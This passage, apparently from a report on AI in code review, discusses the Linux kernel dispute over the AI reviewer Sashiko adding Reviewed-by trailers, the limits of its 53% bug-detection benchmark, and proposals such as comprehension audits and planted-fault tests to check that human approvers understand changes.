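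Shen and Tamkin's experiment on learning with AI supports one link in the loop, but it didn't follow experienced reviewers over time. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to measure the same reviewers' ability to find faults over several years, and compare those who read closely with those who leave most of the reading to AI. People who have never reviewed without AI would be especially informative, because they have no earlier skill to rely on. Newman and colleagues' survey included only 209 such respondents (8%), too few to show whether they build the same knowledge of a codebase as their older colleagues did.

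## The Linux kernel dispute over reviews signed by a bot

Surveys cover reviewers' general habits, while the Linux kernel's public mailing lists also record how developers reacted to a particular event. In May 2026, the AI reviewer Sashiko endorsed a patch with a Reviewed-by trailer, the line kernel developers use to vouch that they have reviewed a change. Nine days after the first complaint, Jonathan Corbet added a rule to the kernel's documentation that only a person may offer this trailer.

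### Who built Sashiko and who pays for it

Roman Gushchin, who works at Google, announced Sashiko on March 17, 2026. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) wrote that Google pays for the computing and that the Linux Foundation owns the code, which is open source. Sashiko did its reviews with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model that is not open source.

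Developers can run Sashiko with a different model, but few could match the public service on their own machines. Gushchin later said that an average review used 3.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. He remembered getting at most about 100 tokens a second from open models on a laptop. At that rate, one review would take almost ten hours.

AI also helped build the reviewer. Gushchin wrote most of Sashiko with Google's coding tool, and its instructions grew out of a set by Chris Mason, another kernel developer. That set includes guides to individual parts of the kernel. Mason (2026) said these guides were mostly AI-generated and expected people to find mistakes in them. A mistake in one guide could affect every review of that part of the kernel.

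### From patch to report in 11 stages

The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the documentation for one version of the tool, divides each review into 11 stages. In the first seven, the model examines the patch from a different angle each time:

1. The purpose of the change and its overall design
2. Whether the code does what the description claims
3. Errors in logic as the code runs
4. Memory and other resources that the code fails to release or uses after releasing
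5. Conflicts between pieces of code that run at the same time
6. Security holes
7. Correct handling of hardware

The eighth stage merges duplicate findings. The ninth compares the remaining concerns with ones the model dismissed, and keeps those that the code supports. The tenth checks the findings again, removes false positives and estimates how serious each problem is, and the last writes the report as an email.

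All seven readings come from the same model, so they are not independent reviews. The second stage may also miss a mistake that the author made in both the code and the description.

### How the findings reach developers

By default, Sashiko posts its reviews only on a website. Each subsystem, a part of the kernel with its own maintainers, has to opt in to get them by email. Sean Christopherson (2026) wanted the emails for KVM, the kernel's virtualization code, because Sashiko had found many bugs there that would have been painful to track down later. In *Sashiko reviews for the LSM mailing list*, another developer, Mickaël, found most of its reviews of one security feature valuable but the website too easy to forget.

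Maintainers who opt in can have Sashiko email only the patch's author, copy the maintainers or reply to the whole list. Danilo Krummrich, a maintainer who likes the tool, worried that authors who got private emails would rewrite their patches to satisfy the tool before anyone else had discussed the findings. Krummrich wanted the emails to include an instruction to raise the findings on the list first. Otherwise an author could change a patch's direction because of an AI review without any maintainer agreeing.

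### What the 53% figure measures

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs and reported that it found 53% of them (53.6% in the project's documentation). The bugs came from repairs with a Fixes trailer, which identifies the earlier commit that introduced the bug. A tester can therefore run Sashiko on that commit and check whether it reports the bug.

Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs. The Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko* reports this without drawing a conclusion, but the documentation for version 0.2.5 infers from it that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level.

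That conclusion doesn't follow, because the sample leaves out every bug that people caught in review. When a reviewer spots a bug on the mailing list, the author corrects the patch before a maintainer merges it, so no later commit needs a Fixes trailer. Human reviewers would score zero on this test however good they were.

Suppose authors submit patches containing 100 bugs. Reviewers catch 80, and the other 20 get into the kernel, where someone eventually repairs them. Sashiko finds 53% of those 20, or about 11. How it compares with people depends on how many of the other 80 it would have found:

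| | Of the 80 bugs people caught | Of the 20 bugs people missed | Of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Sashiko, if it finds 30% of the bugs people caught | 24 | 11 | 35 |
| Sashiko, if it finds 90% of the bugs people caught | 72 | 11 | 83 |

Gushchin's test covers only the middle column, so it would give the same result whether Sashiko was much worse than people or slightly better. A sample of bugs that people caught and Sashiko missed would be just as misleading in the other direction, because Sashiko would score zero on it.

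The benchmark by Yang and colleagues included bugs that people had caught and bugs they had missed, and the models did better on those that people had caught. Sashiko may therefore find more than 53% of the bugs that kernel reviewers catch, but Gushchin's figure doesn't establish this.

The figure does show how often an AI reviewer could stop bugs that people miss. If patch authors had received Sashiko's reviews and acted on every correct finding, about 536 of the 1,000 bugs would not have reached the kernel. This is a strong reason to add Sashiko to human review, but not to drop human review, because the test doesn't measure how many bugs only people catch.

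The figure is approximate even as a measure of added protection. Gushchin pointed out that some bugs in the test, such as performance problems, are hard or impossible to see by reading the code, so no reviewer could score 100%. The score had also risen from the low 30s in a couple of months as the developers changed the model and the instructions. If they adjusted the instructions using the same bugs they tested on, Sashiko would probably do worse on new patches.

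The test also doesn't count false positives. Gushchin wanted to measure them using a set of commits known to have no faults. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), who helps maintain the kernel's memory-management code, doubted that the kernel contained any perfect commits.

### The objection to the bot's trailer

By mid-May, Sashiko was also sending emails when it found nothing wrong, and these contained a Reviewed-by trailer. Gushchin wanted maintainers to learn that a review was clean without having to check the website. Gushchin had asked Guenter Roeck, who maintains the kernel's hardware-monitoring code, before turning on the feature for that code.

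Krzysztof Kozlowski, another kernel developer, saw one of the trailers and objected on May 16. In *Stop false review statements* (Kozlowski, 2026), he argued that a bot is a tool and cannot make the "Reviewer's statement of oversight," the text in the kernel's documentation that defines the trailer.

Anyone who offers a Reviewed-by makes that statement, which has four parts. The reviewer has done a technical review to judge whether the patch is ready for the kernel. They have told the author about any concerns and are satisfied with the response. They believe the change is worthwhile and know of no problem that should keep it out. Finally, they don't guarantee that the change will work.

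Kozlowski relied on the wording of the statement and the documentation. The statement begins with "I," and the documentation calls the trailer a "statement of opinion" that any interested reviewer who has done the work can offer. In Kozlowski's view, a tool has no opinions and is not a reviewer.

Roeck replied that the kernel's AI policy covered contributions and that no rule stopped an AI agent from offering a Reviewed-by. Until shown an official policy, Roeck would treat Kozlowski's reading as only an opinion and ignore it in the code Roeck maintained. After several weeks of Sashiko's reviews, Roeck trusted its feedback "significantly more than human reviews." Sashiko had found many real bugs, including some in patches that already had a Reviewed-by, presumably from a person.

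Roeck's experience is good evidence that Sashiko's bug reports are useful. But Sashiko sent the trailer when it had no bugs to report, and a clean review is harder to evaluate, as Jani Nikula, who works on graphics drivers, pointed out two days later. A maintainer can check a reported bug against the code, but a clean review doesn't show how thorough it was. The result may also vary with the model and the amount of computing used, even though the name on the trailer stays the same.

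The 53% figure gives a rough idea of how much a clean review lowers the risk of a bug. Suppose one patch in ten still has a bug after people have reviewed it. Out of 100 such patches, Sashiko would catch about five of the ten bugs. Even if it never raised a false alarm, about 5% of the patches it passed would still have a bug. Halving the risk is useful, but a clean review doesn't mean that anybody considers the patch worthwhile.

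### Scale, learning and the duty to answer

Laurent Pinchart, also a kernel maintainer, agreed with part of the case for treating Sashiko like any other reviewer. He accepted that maintainers already trust some people's Reviewed-by trailers enough to skip reading the patch, ignore other people's completely, and could decide for themselves how far to trust a bot. But he saw important differences between Sashiko and other reviewers.

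One concern was scale, since a bot produces far more reviews than a person. Kozlowski added that people rarely bother to review trivial patches, whereas Sashiko can add a Reviewed-by trailer to every one. If almost every patch had one, maintainers would learn less from seeing it.

Another was learning. The kernel needs more skilled reviewers, so Pinchart was happy for newcomers to offer a Reviewed-by even if they missed something, provided they were trying to improve. A maintainer who corrects a newcomer may gain a better reviewer. Correcting a bot doesn't have that effect, though Pinchart acknowledged that developers can improve the tool when they learn of its mistakes. In August, however, a developer named Miquèl, writing about the kernel's flash-storage code in *Sashiko to track linux-mtd*, was still complaining that there was no way to tell Sashiko that a problem it reported didn't exist.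 Miquèl nonetheless wanted it to act as a regular reviewer.

Pinchart most strongly opposed making authors act on AI reviews. Pinchart saw using such tools, including ones that depend on closed models, as a personal ethical decision that maintainers could make for themselves but should not impose on people who send them patches. Mauro Carvalho Chehab disagreed and wanted authors to consider reports from any bot, whatever technology it used. Chehab thought a tool that was right only 20–30% of the time could still be worthwhile if it was good at finding security holes.

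The same disagreement had come up in March. According to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*, Andrew Morton proposed requiring contributors of memory-management patches to respond to Sashiko's feedback, and Stoakes and others objected.

Kernel maintainers differ on whether contributors must respond to the bot's reviews. In an announcement that Paolo Bonzini (2026) quotes, Christopherson told KVM contributors that they need not reply to the bot unless the maintainers responsible for their code said otherwise. In July, however, Roeck told the developer of a driver for Altera chips to address Sashiko's findings or explain why they were false positives.

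Roeck, a maintainer, says that AI feedback is more trustworthy than human reviews, but still decides which findings to enforce. When Sashiko flagged the way a later version of the same driver registered itself with the kernel, the author offered to consider the change in a future series. Roeck (2026) agreed and told the author to ignore the report for now.

### Opposite estimates of the false positives

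A duty to answer the bot is a small burden if most of its findings are right and a large one if most are wrong. Kernel developers gave very different estimates:

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski | 80–90% false positives | Personal experience |
| Roeck | 80–90% true positives | Personal experience |
| Stoakes | About half noise | One of Stoakes's own patch series, in March |
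| Sashiko's documentation | Less than about 20% false positives, most of them debatable | A limited number of manual checks |

If Sashiko reports ten problems and the patch's author has to answer them all, the author would have to explain one or two false positives at Roeck's rate, but eight or nine at Kozlowski's.

Kozlowski and Roeck could both be describing their own experience accurately. They maintain different parts of the kernel, and Sashiko may review some parts better than others. Kozlowski had also stopped reading the reviews by then, while Roeck had chosen to receive them.

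They may also have meant different things by a false positive. Suppose two of Sashiko's ten findings are wrong, five are correct but trivial or about old code, and three are worth fixing. One maintainer would count 20% of the ten as false positives, and another 70%. Findings about old code are also unevenly spread. Brian Exelbierd's *What's actually in a Sashiko review?* found that most reviews did not mention code outside the patch, but those that did often had several such comments. An author receiving one of these reviews could easily conclude that the tool produced mostly noise.

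Neither estimate came with a count. Two maintainers could settle the question by independently labeling the same few hundred findings from both their subsystems as wrong, trivial, about old code, or worth fixing.

### How the bot and the rule changed

Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works on the tools kernel developers use to handle patches, gave a practical reason for keeping the bot's name out of the trailer. Adding yourself to a commit means taking responsibility for it, and many tools automatically send later messages about that code to everyone listed as a reviewer. If a listed reviewer is a bot, someone who needs help with a bug may be writing to an address that no person reads.

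Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, agreed that automated tools should not add Reviewed-by trailers. Gushchin pointed out that tools had appeared in Reported-by trailers for years, but Kroah-Hartman considered those different because they record that a tool found a problem. Gushchin paused the bot's Reviewed-by trailers less than eight hours after Kozlowski's complaint. He then accepted Kroah-Hartman's suggestion to report a clean review in ordinary text, with a link, so that other tools would not mistake the text for a trailer.

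Some developers wanted a special trailer instead, such as "AI-analysed-by" or Corbet's suggestion, "Scanned-by." Theodore Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 file system, noted that "Scanned-by" would not show what the scan had found. Kozlowski saw no reason to record the scan at all, since the kernel's history doesn't list every other automatic checker run on a patch.

Kozlowski also proposed a change to the documentation on the day of the complaint. The first version said that a reviewer must be a person. Vlastimil Babka supported it in an email that Randy Dunlap (2026) endorsed. Babka explained that the trailer was for people, whether or not they used a tool, and that a review also means agreeing with the design and deciding whether the change makes sense at all.

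David Hildenbrand (2026) suggested borrowing the phrase "known identity" from the rule for Signed-off-by. Kozlowski accepted this because nobody can hold an anonymous reviewer accountable. The second version, Kozlowski's *Clarify that "reviewer" is a person*, allows a Reviewed-by from any interested reviewer "who has done the work and is a person with known identity."

On May 25, Corbet accepted the patch into the Linux kernel documentation tree he maintains. It added the explicit policy Roeck had asked for.

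The new wording specifies who may offer a Reviewed-by tag but still lets reviewers use Sashiko, as Babka wanted. Someone who offers the tag after reading only Sashiko's report that it found no problems breaks the older condition that a reviewer must have done the work. But as with a ban on Copilot's approvals, the record then shows a person's name and omits the AI's part in the decision.

### The assumption behind the old rule

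Corbet (2026), who had written the original reviewer's statement, conceded in the May thread that it didn't address language models because no one was really thinking about automated reviewers at the time. Kozlowski was therefore right that Corbet and the others who agreed to the statement meant human reviewers, but they hadn't written that down, as Roeck pointed out.

Nobody needed to write it down while only people could review a patch, and other practices depended on the same assumption. Nikula explained that parts of the graphics code require at least two people to be involved before a change goes in, and that a Reviewed-by is one way to show this. A committer who counted the author's name and Sashiko's trailer would have found two names, only one of them a person's. Nikula expected the two-person requirement to remain even if the kernel found another way to record AI reviews.

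Other projects may have similar gaps if their rules mention a "reviewer" or an "approval" without requiring a human, especially now that GitHub can count Copilot's approvals.

The dispute is poor evidence of how often such problems occur. It began with one email, and only people who cared enough to reply took part. The thread doesn't show how many Reviewed-by trailers Sashiko sent, how many ended up in the kernel's permanent history, or whether a maintainer ever accepted a patch because of one.

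During the argument, Chehab searched the kernel's commit messages and found 138 lines that mentioned Sashiko, compared with 13,140 for Smatch, a much older checker. But the count includes lines that credit Sashiko with finding a bug, so it can't show how often people relied on its approval.

### Faulty changes approved after an AI review

Kozlowski mentioned one case in which Sashiko, an AI reviewer, gave a Reviewed-by to a one-line patch that the maintainer still found inadequate. Keeping a human in the loop is meant to catch patches like this.

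Human-in-the-loop rules fail when an AI reviewer passes a faulty change and a person then approves it. The kernel thread contains no documented case of this. Neither do the studies of repository records by Duma, Bodkin, He and their colleagues, which count reviews but don't trace faults back to an AI's verdict and the human approval that followed. None of this work was a search for such cases across open source, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence that they are rare.

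Sashiko missed about 464 bugs in Gushchin's test that people had also overlooked. But people had accepted those patches before Sashiko examined them, so the bugs aren't examples of people relying on its verdict.

The kernel would be a good source of real cases. Sashiko publishes its reviews, the emails are dated, and Fixes trailers link each repair to the patch that introduced the bug. A researcher could start with bugs that entered the kernel after March 2026, then select those where Sashiko had found nothing wrong with the final version of the patch before someone offered a Reviewed-by.

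It would still be difficult to show that the AI's verdict influenced the reviewer. Unless the reviewer mentioned relying on Sashiko, the researcher would have to compare many patches and test whether people missed more bugs after seeing a clean AI review. The bugs in both groups would need to be equally hard to find, because those that Sashiko misses may also be harder for people to spot.

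## Ways to test whether the approver understood the change

If a project's records don't show whether a reviewer judged a patch, the project can ask the reviewer to explain the change. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed a formal procedure for this in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They designed it for companies that develop advanced AI, and it has not yet had a real-world trial.

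### How a comprehension audit works

Auditors choose pieces of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They pick some because the work is important or the records suggest nobody looked closely, and others at random to follow trends. They then read the code, the results and the records of past decisions, and prepare their questions without telling the people responsible.

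Those people learn of the audit only when the auditors schedule a meeting, which must take place before they have time to learn what they should already have known. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the company pauses the work until it does.

The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. The people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze them or produce answers, and they must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work. Every important aspect needs at least one person who can answer for it, but nobody has to know everything.

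The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, and a single critical gap means a fail. After a fail, the company pauses the release of every system that depends on the work until the team fills the gap and the auditors confirm the fix. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal to a review board, and managers should not discipline anyone for a failed audit.

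The grade measures understanding, not the quality of the work. In one of the paper's two fictional examples, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure passes because it can explain what it put off. In the other, a team answers general questions about its design well but fails on a follow-up.

The auditor would question whoever approved the calendar library fix. Someone who had read only Copilot's overview might know that the new code treats birthdays differently from meetings, but would probably struggle to explain why, or to say what happens when a user in another time zone opens the same calendar.

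### How many approvals to audit

If a share *p* of a project's approvals would fail an audit, one approval chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the results are independent, *n* approvals all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a chance *d* of finding at least one failure, the project needs:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ *d*

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient number, rounded up:

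*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 25% and *d* = 99%, this is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01, so the project needs 17 audits. For *p* = 5%, it is ln(0.01) / ln(0.95) = 89.8, or 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers:

| Share of approvals that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
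| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A small project needs somewhat fewer audits, because the formula assumes a large number of approvals. If the calendar library approved only 40 changes in a quarter and 10 of them would fail an audit, 13 random audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one of those 10.

The formula also assumes that an audit always exposes a lack of understanding. If auditors recognize only 60% of the failures, the 25% in the example shrinks to an effective 15%, and the project needs 29 audits instead of 17.

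Seventeen audits can reveal a widespread problem but can't measure it. If one fails, the share of all approvals that would fail could be anywhere from under 1% to about 29%. If all 17 pass, a share as high as 25% is very unlikely, but a project where 5% of approvals would fail has a 42% chance of the same result.

### What a volunteer project could afford

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits at an AI company would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours of staff time. The estimate excludes the auditors' training. The five volunteers in the earlier example have 260 hours a quarter between them, enough for fewer than six audits even if they did no code review.

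A pull request is much smaller than the work these audits cover, so a project could use a shorter version. An auditor might prepare for an hour and then question the approver on a 15-minute call, which would take an hour and a half of volunteer time between them. Seventeen of these audits would take a tenth of the quarter's hours, but 90 would take more than half.

Even the less time-consuming version takes time away from reading code. The 25.5 hours spent on 17 audits would be enough for 51 careful half-hour reviews. The audits are worthwhile only if they reveal a problem the project can fix, or if people review more carefully because they expect questions. They also take the most time from the volunteers who approve the most changes, and those volunteers can respond by leaving.

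The project would also have trouble finding an auditor, because most people who know the calendar code well enough to ask good questions also approve changes to it. They could audit each other, but they might be lenient, knowing that their roles would later be reversed. Bodkin and colleagues worry about a similar conflict when an auditor depends on the audited company for money or access. Two projects with related code could exchange auditors, or a company that relies on the library could pay for one.

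A volunteer who reviews code on Sunday evenings may not be free for a call within two days, and putting their work on hold for that reason would be unfair to people with jobs. Written questions would be easier to arrange, but the approver could get the answers from a language model.

An AI company can halt a release and order a team to learn its own code, but a volunteer project can't order anyone to study code. It could hold the next release until someone can explain the change, or undo the change if nobody offers to. Undoing the calendar fix would bring back the crash, so it might be better to keep the fix and accept no more changes to that file until a person has studied it. These sanctions apply to the code, so they are easier to impose than taking away a maintainer's right to approve changes.

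### Whether accountability makes people check

Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make people more careful even when nobody audits them, and cite 1996 research on automated flight. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, published that year, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported two simulated-flight experiments with automated aids, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the aids were significantly more likely to check them, and made significantly fewer automation-related errors, than people who did not.

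Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment from the same research program that illustrates such a task, although it did not test accountability. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid gave wrong advice on six other occasions, and the students who had it followed that advice an average of 3.9 times. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

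Mosier and colleagues compared people who felt accountable with people who didn't, so their result can't show that a project would get the same benefit by making people accountable. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. In *Automation Bias*, which may describe the same pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Performance differed only when the researchers later compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt.

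Other evidence is more favorable but limited. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people supervising automation, and reports that accountability reduced errors in both. Wilkins then had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview afterward, similar to an audit. The two groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, but not on how accountable people said they felt.

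In the flight tasks, as in code review, people had a mostly reliable aid and could check it against other information. But checking Copilot's verdict on a difficult change can take half an hour, much longer than glancing at a gauge. A reviewer who feels accountable but has no time may still approve the change without reading it.

The experiments were also short, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Maintainers approve changes for years, and their habits may drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for agents' changes rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience with them.

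What people are accountable for may matter too. Fedora's policy holds a person accountable for accepting a contribution. In the flight experiments, the people who checked more felt accountable for how they used the automation. An audit that asks what the approver looked at, and why they trusted the AI's report, comes closer to that kind of accountability. The research is a good reason to try such questions, but it doesn't show how many more faults a project would catch.

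### Lighter measures

A project could also change its ordinary reviews, which would cost less than examining people afterward.

| Measure | How it could help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A written reason with each approval | The approver has to say what they checked, and others can question it | A few minutes per approval |
| Human review before the AI's | The AI cannot steer the first reading | A full reading of each change |
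| Known faults planted in test changes | The project learns how often reviewers approve them | Reviewers' time and trust |
| Stricter review for risky code only | People spend their time where mistakes would do the most harm | Less attention to other code |
| Limits on incoming changes | Reviewers have longer for each change | The project turns away some good work |

A written reason is useful if it names something the approver tried. A colleague can verify "Checked a birthday and a meeting that runs past midnight", but "reviewed, no issues" adds nothing to a click on Approve. The flight research gives some indirect support for asking for reasons, because writing one makes people account for how they checked. But a language model can write a convincing reason, and reviewers may start to write theirs as automatically as Bainbridge's plant operators filled in their logs. Written reasons are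 probably most valuable when someone occasionally asks the approver about them.

A project on GitHub can easily put the human review first by leaving Copilot's automatic reviews off and requesting a Copilot review only after a person has submitted theirs. The person can still change their mind, and the project gets a dated record of what they thought without the AI. But reviewers lose the AI's help in understanding the change, which is what most reviewers surveyed by Newman and colleagues used it for. The tool that Kamalı and colleagues envision instead displays the AI's full analysis next to the code.

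Tufano and colleagues recommended reading the code first but did not test this advice, and a similar instruction was not enough for the mammogram readers. In the nearest trial in code review, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Meta hid AI-written patches from reviewers until they asked for them. Reviewers who saw the patches immediately had felt they had to check them as well as the author's code. The trial measured time, so it doesn't show whether hiding the patches made reviewers judge the code more independently.

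Academic reviewing has used the same order. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) studied reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, who received an AI's comments after writing their reviews. But the AI commented on the reviews and did not give a competing verdict on the papers.

Planting faults would be the most direct way to measure how often people approve changes they don't understand. Someone the maintainers trust would submit a change with a fault that the AI reviewer is known to miss, then count how many people approve it. If the AI can find the fault, the test shows only whether people read its report.

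*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) shows how to design such a test, though it tested an AI system's checks and not human approvers. The system's developers put 65 faulty changes and 69 sound ones through the checks, which stopped 64 of the faulty ones. They also examined whether each rejection named the planted fault. Of the 46 faulty changes that the system's code reviewer rejected, it rejected 44 for the right reason. A project would need to include sound changes and examine the reasons for rejection, because a maintainer could otherwise pass without finding the fault, either by rejecting everything or by rejecting the calendar fix over its variable names.

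Maintainers must agree beforehand to any test that uses deliberately faulty code, and the project must make sure that nobody can merge that code. In 2021 the Linux kernel's developers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent faulty patches without the maintainers' consent. Each test also takes review time for a change the project will throw away, so a small library could run only a few a year.

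People can't read every change closely, so a project can review risky code more strictly than the rest. If the five volunteers receive 120 changes a week, they have 10 minutes for each. If 25 of the changes affect passwords or dates, they could spend half an hour on each of those and still have almost five minutes for each of the others. The project can enforce this by naming a code owner for the risky files. Deciding what is risky is difficult, since a four-line fix can look harmless.

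Newman and colleagues found that 36% of the survey respondents asked about managing their attention had judged a change's risk to decide how closely to read it. They also mention RADAR, a Meta system that automates the review of low-risk changes.

Limits on incoming changes give reviewers more time but don't ensure that they use it well. One such limit is to refuse changes above a certain size. Only 18% of respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey had used this or seen it used, but roughly six in ten of those ranked it among the two most helpful measures they knew. These are opinions from one company, and Newman and colleagues caution that a measure people find helpful may not be effective.

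Limits on pull requests can also drive away people who might have become reviewers. In a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, about 30% of people whose pull requests were not accepted said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. A limit on each person's open pull requests would harm newcomers less than a ban on first-time contributors, because newcomers rarely submit many at once.

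### Rehearsed answers and better AI reviewers

People could pass an audit without having understood the change when they approved it. A maintainer who hears on Monday about a call on Wednesday can ask an AI to explain the calendar fix and memorize the answers. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unexpected follow-up questions to catch this, but two days is enough time to prepare for anything an auditor might ask about a four-line fix. The project would gain a maintainer who understands the code, but its audits would underestimate how many approvals were nominal. Audits of larger changes would be more reliable because those changes are harder to learn quickly.

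A more fundamental objection is that projects should spend their effort on better AI reviewers. Newman and colleagues cite research arguing that coding agents have made human inspection obsolete, and note that the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code. A practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues took a less drastic view, saying that a team with more pull requests than it can read must either add an automated first review or accept that human review becomes "performative."

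This objection is strong when the goal is to catch faults. In the earlier example, an AI reviewer caught 50 of 100 faulty changes and an attentive maintainer caught 20 more, so 30 passed. If a newer model caught 80 alone, only 20 would pass even if the maintainer approved everything unread. An attentive maintainer who still caught 40% of those 20 would reduce the number to 12, but the remaining faults would probably be harder to find. If the maintainer caught only 10%, hours of review would stop just two faulty changes and 18 would pass.

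Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has proved it adequate. That standard is reasonable for companies whose AI is helping to build more powerful AI, where a missed fault could do serious harm. It is harder to defend for a calendar library, since nobody ever proved that its human reviewers were adequate. The better reason for the library to keep people involved is that somebody still has to know the date code well enough to repair it.

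If a library has people review changes before the AI does, its maintainers can count the faults that people recorded and the AI then missed. If reviewers of the date code keep finding such faults, their reviews are worth the time. If reviewers of the manual find none in a year, either the AI has become good enough for the manual or the reviewers have stopped reading. Planting a few mistakes would show which.
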